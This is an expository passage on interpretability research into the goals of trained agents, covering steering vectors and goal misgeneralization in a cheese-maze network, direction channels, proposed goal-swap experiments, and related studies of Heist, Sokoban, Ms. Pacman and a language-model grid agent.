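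Turner thinks it is reasonable to say that the top-right vector makes the network "want" the corner more, though he could imagine changing his mind. He uses "want", like "cheese-seeking motivation", to mean only that something steers the policy toward that target in certain contexts. Grietzer observed that a real path to the corner also increases the agent's attraction to the top right, so in this sense the path would change what the agent wants too.

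### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

The maze vectors led the team to propose a much broader claim, the algebraic value-editing conjecture. Under this conjecture, researchers can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model, without retraining it, by adding and subtracting differences between activations. For example, they might take the difference between a language model's activations on prompts that invite nice replies and on prompts that invite unkind ones, then add this "niceness vector" to later passes. According to the blog post by Mini and colleagues, Turner at first gave a 60% probability that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results.

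The practical part of this conjecture has held up well, since adding vectors to a language model's activations has become a common way to change its output. In a later comment on the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner cited Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic model edited to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, as support for his early prediction. But a change in output doesn't show that an edit changed a value. In Karvonen's chess model, for example, adding a skill vector improved play by changing the model's estimate of the players' skill. More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire has argued that straight-line edits, such as adding a steering vector, often don't fit the shape of a model's representations. Its demonstration of *manifold steering* in the language model Llama compares moving the activations along a straight line with moving them around a circle that better matches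 how the model represents the concept. If straight-line edits also fit values poorly, a steering vector could fail to change a value that the model represents, so failed edits like those in the maze are only weak evidence that there was no value to change.

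## How the maze agent's behaviour supplied the goal labels

The researchers who ran the steering experiments assumed that the maze agent had a cheese goal and a corner goal, and tried to strengthen or weaken each. They based these labels on the design of the training task and on watching where the agent went. Nobody had found the two goals in the network's activations.

### Two destinations chosen in advance

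*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with proposing, in 2019, a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the real target. Langosco and colleagues built the maze task to test this idea, with the cheese as the target and the top right corner as the location.

Mini and colleagues used the same two destinations when they measured the agent's behaviour. They sampled 10,000 mazes, ran the agent once in each, and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded mazes without a decision square, since the agent doesn't have to choose between the destinations in those mazes, and mazes with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

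Labelling goals by the agent's behaviour is a sensible way to study how it chooses between the cheese and the corner, but it can't show that those are the agent's two options. The main analysis predicts only whether the agent reached the cheese, so an agent that got stuck in a dead end counts the same as one that walked to the corner.

An agent could always go up at a decision square and then follow that path to its end. It would seem to be seeking the cheese in mazes where the path to the cheese starts upwards and the corner in the others, although its rule involves neither place.

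### Three distances that predict the outcome

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability *P* of an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements:

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃.

Here *P* is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, each *d* is a distance in the maze, and each *b* is a regression coefficient fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means a longer distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

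The researchers tried eleven measurements, one at a time. Six predicted the outcome better than always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese, and all six were distances from the cheese to another place in the maze. The final predictor used three of these distances and was right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
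|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, and predicts 77.3% of outcomes by itself. In one maze in Mini and colleagues' blog post, the agent makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

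### Distances that rise and fall together

Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. In these mazes, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. This collinearity makes their coefficients hard to interpret. If *d*₂ and *d*₃ are nearly equal, then −1 × *d*₂ is nearly the same as −3 × *d*₂ + 2 × *d*₃, so the regression can give *d*₃ a positive coefficient without predicting much worse.

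A standard measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of one variable's variation that the other variables account for. A correlation of 0.886 gives *R*² = 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65, and anything above 4 is a warning sign. With all six predictive distances in the regression, the two straight-line distances between the cheese and the top right have factors of about 108.

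The first version of the analysis in the blog post included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right corner. Its coefficient was positive, so the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the corner was further away. The team had expected the opposite, because a decision square far from the corner is less like the places where the agent found cheese in training. One reader was not surprised, since an agent that avoids effort should be less inclined to go to a distant corner. Another reader, Dan Braun, warned that even the sign could be misleading when variables are correlated.

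Peli Grietzer's follow-up post (2023), written with feedback and further tests from Turner, responded to Braun's warning. Grietzer refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and checked which coefficients kept their sign. The three in the table stayed negative, while the others shrank to almost nothing or changed sign. The fourth distance was one of the unstable ones, so the team dropped it as a statistical artefact. Its coefficient was the only one that suggested the agent was considering the length of the walk to the corner, although an unstable coefficient is poor evidence for or against that idea.

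The three variables that survived are not equally well supported. When Grietzer ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, the coefficient for the distance between the cheese and the corner changed sign a few times, though the paper reports that it never did. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese kept its sign, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving that variable out did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer therefore regards its influence as only weakly supported. The original post had presented that influence as one of its main results, and Turner later said he would have left it out of the summary.

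### The destinations that didn't fit

The agent doesn't always go to the cheese or the corner. In the maze for seed 0, it tends to stop in a dead end below the corner. Mini and colleagues write in their blog post that they had dismissed such cases as "exceptions" because they expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal. They call this a mistake and say they had only recently noticed it. They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but they also think its goals are richer than those two.

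The researchers deserve credit for the correction, which shows how the labels affected what they saw. Someone who expects the agent to have two goals can count a walk to the dead end as a failed attempt to reach the corner, when they might otherwise have looked for a rule that leads to both places, such as a tendency to go up and right.

The paper, published later in 2023, barely mentions the correction. Mini and colleagues write that the network can pursue "at least two distinct objectives", the cheese and the corner, and they leave the mazes where it reaches neither to a footnote. The decision-square method couldn't have corrected this, because it has no category for a third destination.

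### What "context-dependent goals" adds

The paper argues that if features of the maze predict where the agent goes, then the agent selects its goal according to context and not at random. But the regression would give the same kind of result for something with no goals. A few distances would predict which of two valleys a ball rolls into when released on a hilly surface, and we wouldn't normally say that the ball has two context-dependent goals.

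Attributing a goal to the agent adds something only if it helps us predict behaviour that we can't predict from the distances. One common sign of a goal is that an agent reaches the same end by different routes. These mazes have only one direct route to each square, so researchers can instead start the agent from many squares. The team's maps of the agent's preferred step at every square show it heading for nearby cheese from several directions, which is better evidence of a cheese goal than the regression. There are exceptions here too, such as a maze where the agent goes to the corner from a square just three tiles north of the cheese.

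A more specific theory of goals does make a prediction about distances. Suppose the cheese has a fixed value *u*, the corner has a fixed value *c*, and each step of delay multiplies a value by γ, a number slightly below 1. An agent that is *n* steps from the cheese and *m* steps from the corner should choose the cheese when

γⁿ × *u* > γᵐ × *c*.

This rule uses only the numbers of steps, so if straight-line distances also affect the agent's behaviour, the agent isn't following the rule. Grietzer takes the results as evidence against such simple rules and for the many small influences that shard theory describes.

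The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner is the stronger evidence for this, because the other straight-line effect proved fragile. But Grietzer also describes a more complicated set of goals that might explain the main effects. The agent could get some value every turn from being near the top right, get a fixed value from reaching the cheese, and not know that the cheese ends the game. He doubts that this explanation would survive a careful test, but it shows how easily one can adjust the supposed goals until they fit the behaviour, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described in general form.

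Goal labels can do more than this when researchers test them on new choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that

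*P*(A before B) = σ( score(A) − score(B) ),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining ones. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, and a short list of scores summarises them well. But Brown and Young define a preference as reaching one object before another, so a high score could mean that the agent wants an object more or that it detects the object more easily.

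### Less desire, poorer detection or a bad habit

The effect of distance in the cheese mazes is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may want cheese less when the cheese is far from the corner, or it may want all cheese equally but detect distant cheese less well. Or it may have no ranking of destinations, only navigation habits that led to the cheese in training and lead elsewhere now.

Some of the effect could have an even more trivial cause. The regression predicts whether the agent *reached* the cheese, and a longer walk gives the agent more chances to take a wrong step, even if it is equally drawn to the cheese throughout. To check this, Grietzer edited mazes by hand, lengthening the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The agent became less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese, so the number of steps does affect the choice itself.

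Poor detection explained much of an agent's behaviour in a closely related case. Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. Much of the apparent preference came from which part of the image's colour signal (red, green or blue) an agent had learned to use. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line using either. An agent that relied on red would have trouble seeing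 a green line and would go to the yellow gem. The random seed used in training could be enough to determine which signal an agent relied on.

The cheese usually can't be invisible to the maze agent in the same way, because channel 55 and other channels midway through the network track its position. Detection could still fail later in the network, because the convolutional layers pass information across the grid only gradually, and the signal from distant cheese may arrive too weak to affect the agent's next step.

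The habit explanation fits the training conditions well. Grietzer notes that almost every decision square in the training mazes was inside the top-right five-by-five region, with the cheese close by. The agent rarely had to choose between distant places, so training did little to correct a habit that would fail in such choices. In the comments on his post, one reader argued that narrow training caused the behaviour and that slightly more varied cheese positions would remove it. Turner expected it to survive many such changes. He also rejected the suggestion that the network was too weak for the task, since a version with a quarter as many channels learned to reach the cheese every time in training.

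Under all three explanations, the agent would reach distant cheese less often, so no regression on distances can distinguish between them. Researchers would have to find out what the network computes just before it picks a step.

### A channel that means "up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a project published in July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared each channel's activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations changed the most. In the original pair and rotated copies of it, they summed to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up, and to 10.4 or less when it wasn't.

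The author then collected 2,000 mazes in which the agent stood on a decision square and the channel's total was above 30. The cheese was in the top-right region, as in training, in 1,000 of them and elsewhere in the other 1,000. In every maze, going up led towards either the cheese or the corner. The table shows which, and whether the agent's most likely route went up.

| Where "up" leads | Cheese in the training region: agent goes up | Agent goes another way | Cheese elsewhere: agent goes up | Agent goes another way |
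|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese | 99.5% | 0% | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| To the corner | 0.2% | 0.3% | 60.4% | 0.5% |

In the training-like mazes, a high total almost always meant that the cheese was up. In the other mazes, going up led to the corner more often than to the cheese, but the agent still went up in about 95% of cases. The decision squares in these mazes were further from both the cheese and the corner on average, and the author didn't control for this, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

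To test whether the channel makes the agent go up, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. Of all the mazes, 15.7% changed from failure to success and 3.5% changed from success to failure.

The edit only weakened the agent's tendency to go up, although those success rates alone might suggest that it had strengthened a goal of reaching the cheese. If the cheese were in the top left, the same edit would presumably make the agent less likely to find it, whereas a stronger goal of reaching the cheese should help in both places. Channel 121 therefore sends the agent to whichever of the cheese and the corner is up, without representing either as a destination.

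Other channels in the layer seem to work similarly. Channel 73 signals "right", and its results nearly match those for channel 121. When it was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the agent went right in 98% of mazes, and about two thirds of the time this led to the corner. The author gives likely directions for eight more channels, such as "down" for 123 and "left" for 112, but checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes. These channels don't fully determine the agent's route. In the original maze, setting 16 of the most important channels to zero changed the agent's behaviour greatly, but it still went to the cheese.

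A commenter described the channels as motivational circuits, in line with shard theory, and the author agreed that the theory fits. It does fit in the general sense that later layers add up many influences. But a channel that means "up" belongs to neither of the shards the team named, the "cheese shard" and the "top-right shard".

### What happens before the direction signal

The study doesn't explain why channel 121 becomes active when up leads to the corner. The channel is often close to zero, so it isn't just a constant push upwards. It also doesn't seem to respond to every opening above the agent. When its total was high at a decision square, going up never took the agent back the way it had come or into an unrelated side passage. An earlier part of the network must have computed that this direction was worth taking.

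That earlier part might represent a destination, choosing between the cheese and the corner and then finding the first step towards its choice. The direction channels would then only carry the result. It might instead trace open paths towards the top right without marking any place as the end, and switch to the cheese only when the cheese is near. Or information about the cheese might be lost at some layer, leaving the route to the corner as a default. Channel 121 would look the same in each case, so the finding doesn't show whether distance weakens the agent's desire for the cheese, weakens its detection of the cheese or exposes a habit of heading for the corner. The author's wild guess is that the agent learned to head for the corner first, and that training stopped before the later cheese-seeking had fully replaced this.

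The table contains one hint that other parts of the network also favour the corner. When the cheese was outside the training region and channel 121 was high, the agent went up in 99% of the mazes where up led to the corner, but in only 89% of those where up led to the cheese. In the remaining 11%, something outweighed a strong "up" signal that would have taken the agent to the cheese.

The master's thesis *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* suggests which layers to examine. It studies a different network, an agent that must collect coloured keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. Probes identified the next object with 97% to 99% accuracy from the second, third and fourth convolutional layers, and with 77% accuracy from a later layer close to the output. Their accuracy for the direction of movement rose from 43% in the second convolutional layer to 67% in that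 later layer. If the cheese agent works similarly, a study of its last convolutional layer would mostly find directions, because the network would have mostly chosen a target by then. However, the keys still in the picture determine which object is next, so a probe could identify that object from the state of the game without detecting a goal.

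## Experiments that vary the goal while holding the world fixed

If the picture of a maze always determines where an agent goes next, a probe that seems to detect the agent's target may only be detecting the picture. A goal-swap test can distinguish the two by changing the target, through training or instructions, while keeping the image the same. None of the main Othello, chess and maze studies ran this test. The MetaOthello experiments resemble it, but they changed the rules of the game instead of the goal.

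Richens and colleagues point out a symmetry that helps explain why experiments have to vary both the world and the goal. An observer needs to know an agent's best behaviour in several environments to work out its reward completely, and its best behaviour for several goals to work out completely how an environment responds to actions. These results concern behaviour and assume a competent agent, but activations raise a similar problem. If a researcher sees a component under only one goal, its activity could depend on the goal, the maze or both.

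### Two mazes and two targets

The simplest version of the experiment uses two mazes that are identical except that the cheese is at A in one and at B in the other. The agent's target is either the cheese or the top-right corner. The table shows what three kinds of component should hold: a record of where the cheese is, a mark for the agent's destination, and a setting for the kind of target it pursues.

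| | Target is the cheese | Target is the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese at A | Record: A. Destination: A. Setting: cheese | Record: A. Destination: corner. Setting: corner |
| Cheese at B | Record: B. Destination: B. Setting: cheese | Record: B. Destination: corner. Setting: corner |

As long as the target is the cheese, a record and a destination match in both mazes, so moving the cheese can't distinguish them. Changing the target can. Let *x*(place, target) be the activation of a channel at the cell for A, given where the cheese is and what the target is. Researchers would compute

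*d*(A) = *x*(A, cheese) − *x*(A, corner),

*d*(B) = *x*(B, cheese) − *x*(B, corner).

If the channel only records the cheese, both differences are 0. If it marks the destination, *d*(A) is 1 and *d*(B) is 0. If the whole channel rises whenever the target is the cheese, both are 1. Real channels may be mixed. For example, if the mark falls from 1 to 0.4 when the agent ignores cheese at A, *d*(A) is 0.6, so the channel records the cheese but also depends partly on the agent's choice. As with any goal-swap test, some of the mazes should require the same next step under both targets. Otherwise, a channel that encodes "up" could be mistaken for one that marks the destination.

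In a network that follows instructions, researchers could also patch activations between runs with the two different targets in the same maze. This would be cleaner than the edits to the maze agent, because both runs would have the same walls and cheese. Mini and colleagues swapped activations between mazes or subtracted activations from a maze without cheese, which could introduce false information about the maze. If the patched agent changed its destination while a probe still found the cheese at A, the edit would pass the survival test too, but it might have changed only the network's record of its instructions.

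### The maze agents that ignore distant cheese

The fifteen versions of the maze agent could support part of this experiment, because Langosco and colleagues varied only the size of the cheese region. Mini and colleagues report that thirteen versions sometimes pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares, but the versions with one-by-one and two-by-two regions didn't. Turner allows for rare exceptions in the two-by-two version.

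If version one or two turned out to have channels that track distant cheese, those channels would serve perception, not motivation. Channel 55 and its neighbours in version five would then probably serve perception too, with the tendency to move toward the cheese coming from later layers.

Nobody appears to have published this check. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the internals of version five only, and so did Mini and colleagues.

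The check would take fairly little work. Researchers could show every version of the network the same mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere, and measure how often the best channels at the same layer peak at the cheese. Channel 55 wouldn't necessarily have the same function in each version, so they would have to compare the best channels or the accuracy of a probe. They would also need a network with random weights as a baseline, because some trace of the cheese's colour probably passes through even untrained layers.

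Finding no such channels would show little, since version one did not need to detect the cheese. Version two is hardly better, because of how the game builds its mazes. The corner square is always open and the square diagonally next to it is always a wall, so the two-by-two region has at most three open squares. An agent that walks into the corner passes through one of the others on the way and could reach any third open square with one more step.

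A comparison of versions three to fifteen avoids this problem, since detecting the cheese was more useful to them during training. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on each version, using about 550 mazes every time. In all thirteen, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. If the channels track distant cheese as well in version three as in version fifteen, something later in the network must account for the improvement. If the tracking improves along with the pursuit, poor detection would be a good explanation of why the agent ignores cheese.

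One weakness is that these networks don't have different rewards. The claim that version one has the goal of reaching the corner is an inference from where the agent goes. The check on the channels doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only that the agent doesn't pursue the cheese.

Networks can also end up with different targets without any deliberate change by researchers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 maze agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and compared the agents' preferences and capabilities. Such a group would be useful for studying the networks' internals, though some of these agents differed in which colours they could detect as well as in what they approached.

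### Four rewards in one game

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents in the same world, the arcade game Ms. Pacman, with a different reward for each. One earned a reward for each dot it ate, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

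The researchers then picked 20 game positions and produced explanations of what each agent would do in every one. They asked 100 people to use an explanation to pick the agent's goal from four options.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
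| Map of the parts of the image that most affect the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The map of important image regions is the most similar of these to the channel pictures from the maze study, and it did worst. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. People most often thought the agent trying to die was eating dots. That isn't surprising, because an agent that flees ghosts and an agent that tries to get caught both have to track the ghosts.

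The reward forecasts worked well for only one goal. People identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one that forecast negative rewards, and they were close to chance on the other three. People did best with the video, but it mostly shows behaviour.

This experiment tested explanations on people and didn't look for components that differ between the agents, so none of the four tests applies. The study took the agents' goals from their reward functions, which gives it a right answer to compare with but assumes that each agent learned the goal its reward was meant to teach. Towers and colleagues have published the four networks' weights, so somebody else could look for the components that differ. The agent rewarded for surviving and the agent penalised for it would make the best pair, because their rewards are exact opposites. A probe for the ghosts'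 positions should work in both, and it would be interesting to find where in the network the same ghost position starts to favour opposite moves.

### The agent that collects keys in order

The master's thesis on the key-collecting agent changed the agent's target by editing its activations. The agent plays Heist, a game from the same family as the cheese mazes. It collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks in front of the gem. Its next target changes during the game, but so does the picture, because each key disappears once collected.

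One experiment in the thesis used a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. The agent took the same route when the blue key was replaced with another key or the gem, so its next step can't explain any difference in the activations. The same channels responded to every object in nearly the same pattern over the walk (the average correlation was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer), but the level of the response differed for each object. In the cheese agent, by contrast, certain channels specifically followed the cheese. But the experiment changed what was in the picture, so the levels could reflect only which object was there.

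In another experiment, the maze had four arms with a different object in each and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer changed how often it did this.

| Edit | Object | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth convolutional layer, +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
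| Fourth convolutional layer, −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second convolutional layer, +0.30 | Red key | 75% |

Here the maze stays the same and the target changes, as the two-by-two experiment requires. The edit also passes the transfer test within these mazes, because it doesn't depend on where the objects are. But it most likely changed what the network represents about the state of the game. Average activations jump each time the agent collects something. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. An agent whose network wrongly represented the blue key as gone would go for the green key without any change in its goals.

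The red key's response to a *negative* number doesn't fit this account, since no stage of the game comes before the start. The thesis suggests that the signal may wrap around somehow, but this is only a guess. A probe could check whether the edited network still registers the blue key. Without that check, the edit passes the survival test only in the weak sense that the agent can still find its way. The upward and downward edits also make the agent pursue different keys, rather than pursue one key more or less strongly, so they aren't a test in both directions.

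The researchers also found, in the same thesis, that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When they set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth every time. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects they contained, so the activations represent places. They fade when the agent collects an object, but the object also disappears from the picture at the same time, so the fading doesn't show whether the activations depend on the objects in view or on the agent's target. Training a second agent on the same pictures, with locks that require the opposite order, would show which it is.

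In all of these experiments, the list of possible goals came from the game. The researchers observed the preference for the blue key in the agent's behaviour, and that preference arose because the locks had always required that key first.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how a trained network plays it, in more detail than any study has for Leela or the maze agent. The network has a memory that carries over from one step to the next, with 96 channels in three layers. The researchers classified 59 of them as path channels. If the "right" path channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square, or to move the player right from it.

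One experiment erased the channels' memory at each step while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action, chosen by the experimenters, in 86.3% of attempts.

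The network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position, so the researchers regard them as part of a learned transition model. Negative activations at walls stop a path and can spread back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them.

These plans are better candidates for intentions than Leela's future moves, because they persist from one move to the next. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second box's move in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term channel. Leela, by contrast, recomputes everything from the new position at each move.

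But an intention to push a box to the right is a plan for reaching some outcome, and doesn't show what makes that outcome worth reaching. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a presentation of the same work, to have found plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function". They call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. The value function is a competition between channels, in which different directions suppress each other until one wins. Without the weights that connect them, the network can't settle on a plan. This explains how the network chooses between routes, but a strong activation might mean only that a route is likely to work.

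The goal seems to enter where the backward paths start. Eight channels mostly mark the target squares, along with some boxes and the agent, and the weights start paths from those squares. The marks show what is in the picture, while the preference for having boxes on targets is apparently built into the weights. The researchers already knew of this preference from the game's rewards, which are 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, −0.1 for each step and 10 for solving the puzzle.

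None of the experiments swapped the goal. An edit to a path channel changes the plan at particular squares, so it wouldn't transfer to other puzzles as a change of goal should. The survival test looks more promising because the network has separate channels for targets and paths, so researchers could check whether the target channels stay the same when they edit the path channels. To swap the goal, they could train another network on the same puzzles but reward it for keeping boxes off the targets. The marks for the targets and the signals at walls should remain, while the backward paths from the targets should disappear or change.

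### A language model's map of a grid

A researcher can easily change a language model's goal by writing a different one in the prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. They then trained probes to decode whether the model represented each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

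A two-layer probe was correct about 70% of the time. On grids where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps usually include the true goal square but also label several squares around it as the goal. The single most probable square was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

The new part of the study compares these maps with the model's behaviour. A model that takes a wrong step may still be pursuing the goal, but with a mistaken map of the grid. For each step, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

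This is a good way to separate beliefs from goals, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A map with the goal in a randomly wrong place would also make some bad steps look right, especially when the agent is close to the goal and a small error can reverse the direction. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good, and 37.4% on the densest grids. Researchers could move the decoded goal by a random amount of the same size and count how many bad steps would look right on that map.

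The model's steps also fit the true grid better than the decoded map overall (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues reasonably attribute this to choosing a single square from a blurry map. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps fit more of the model's steps than the true grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

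It also isn't clear that the model uses the information the probes read. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a second copy of the grid and copied activations across. This changed the model's choice only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

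The researchers also tried to decode the model's plans from its activations. Their best probe predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned about its move, compared with 41.5% before. The best result for predicting all of the next five actions was 7.3%, from activations before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a walk through a grid often repeats the same step.

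The prompt supplied the goal, and the "goal" that the probes found is the location of a square in the text, much as channel 55 encodes the location of the cheese. Moving that square changes both the scene and the destination, so the study didn't include the goal-swap test. None of its edits could pass the other three tests, because the patches replaced information about the grid.

Some of the behavioural experiments suggest that something besides the prompt influences where the model goes. In one set of grids, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. That last figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of runs that took the same path with no key on it. Arghal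 and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competes with the instruction.

The same set-up could easily become the two-by-two experiment. The grid would contain both a key and a flag, and the prompt would set one of them as the model's target. A component might change between the two prompts only because they mention different objects. A third prompt could check for that by setting the flag as the target and mentioning that another player has to reach the key. A representation of the model's own target should be unaffected by the other player's.

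### Inferring rewards from activations

All of these studies start with a list of possible goals. A more ambitious approach would recover the goal from the network without such a list. *High level interpretability*, a 2023 proposal, describes a hypothetical overseer who works out from an agent's internals which object the agent is pursuing, before the agent reaches it.

Recent work on recovering rewards doesn't quite do this. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a language model's training on human feedback, but uses the model's outputs and not its activations. It compares the model before and after that training, on the assumption that training made a response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, that gives

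*R*(*x*, *y*) = log( π_after(*y* | *x*) / π_before(*y* | *x*) ) + a constant for each prompt.

A response whose probability rose from 1% to 4% would get a reward about 1.4 higher than one whose probability stayed the same. In practice, the method trains a separate network to distinguish the trained model's response from several of the original model's responses. Because the method infers rewards from behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies, and *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

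*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) does examine activations. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer to predict the behaviour of agents that visit places in a grid in various orders. Nothing in the data labelled the agents' subgoals, but the researchers could decode them from the later layers with linear probes. This is an advance on probes for objects in the picture. However, the subgoals belong to the agents that produced the data, as the player types did in Baldwin's Othello games, and the researchers call the method "belief state probing". If further training with rewards made the network act for itself, one could test whether it uses the same activations to choose its own subgoals.

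*Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* suggests that an agent's target might be encoded in an internal function that takes in a state of the world and returns how good it is. No single activation would then identify the target, so researchers would have to isolate the function, feed it many possible states and see which ones it rates highest. The same notes observe that changing an agent's information about the world can redirect it even when its objective is fixed, which is probably what happened with channel 55. For the maze agent, researchers would need to find the part of the network that takes in the cheese's location and determines how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. Nobody has yet isolated that part.
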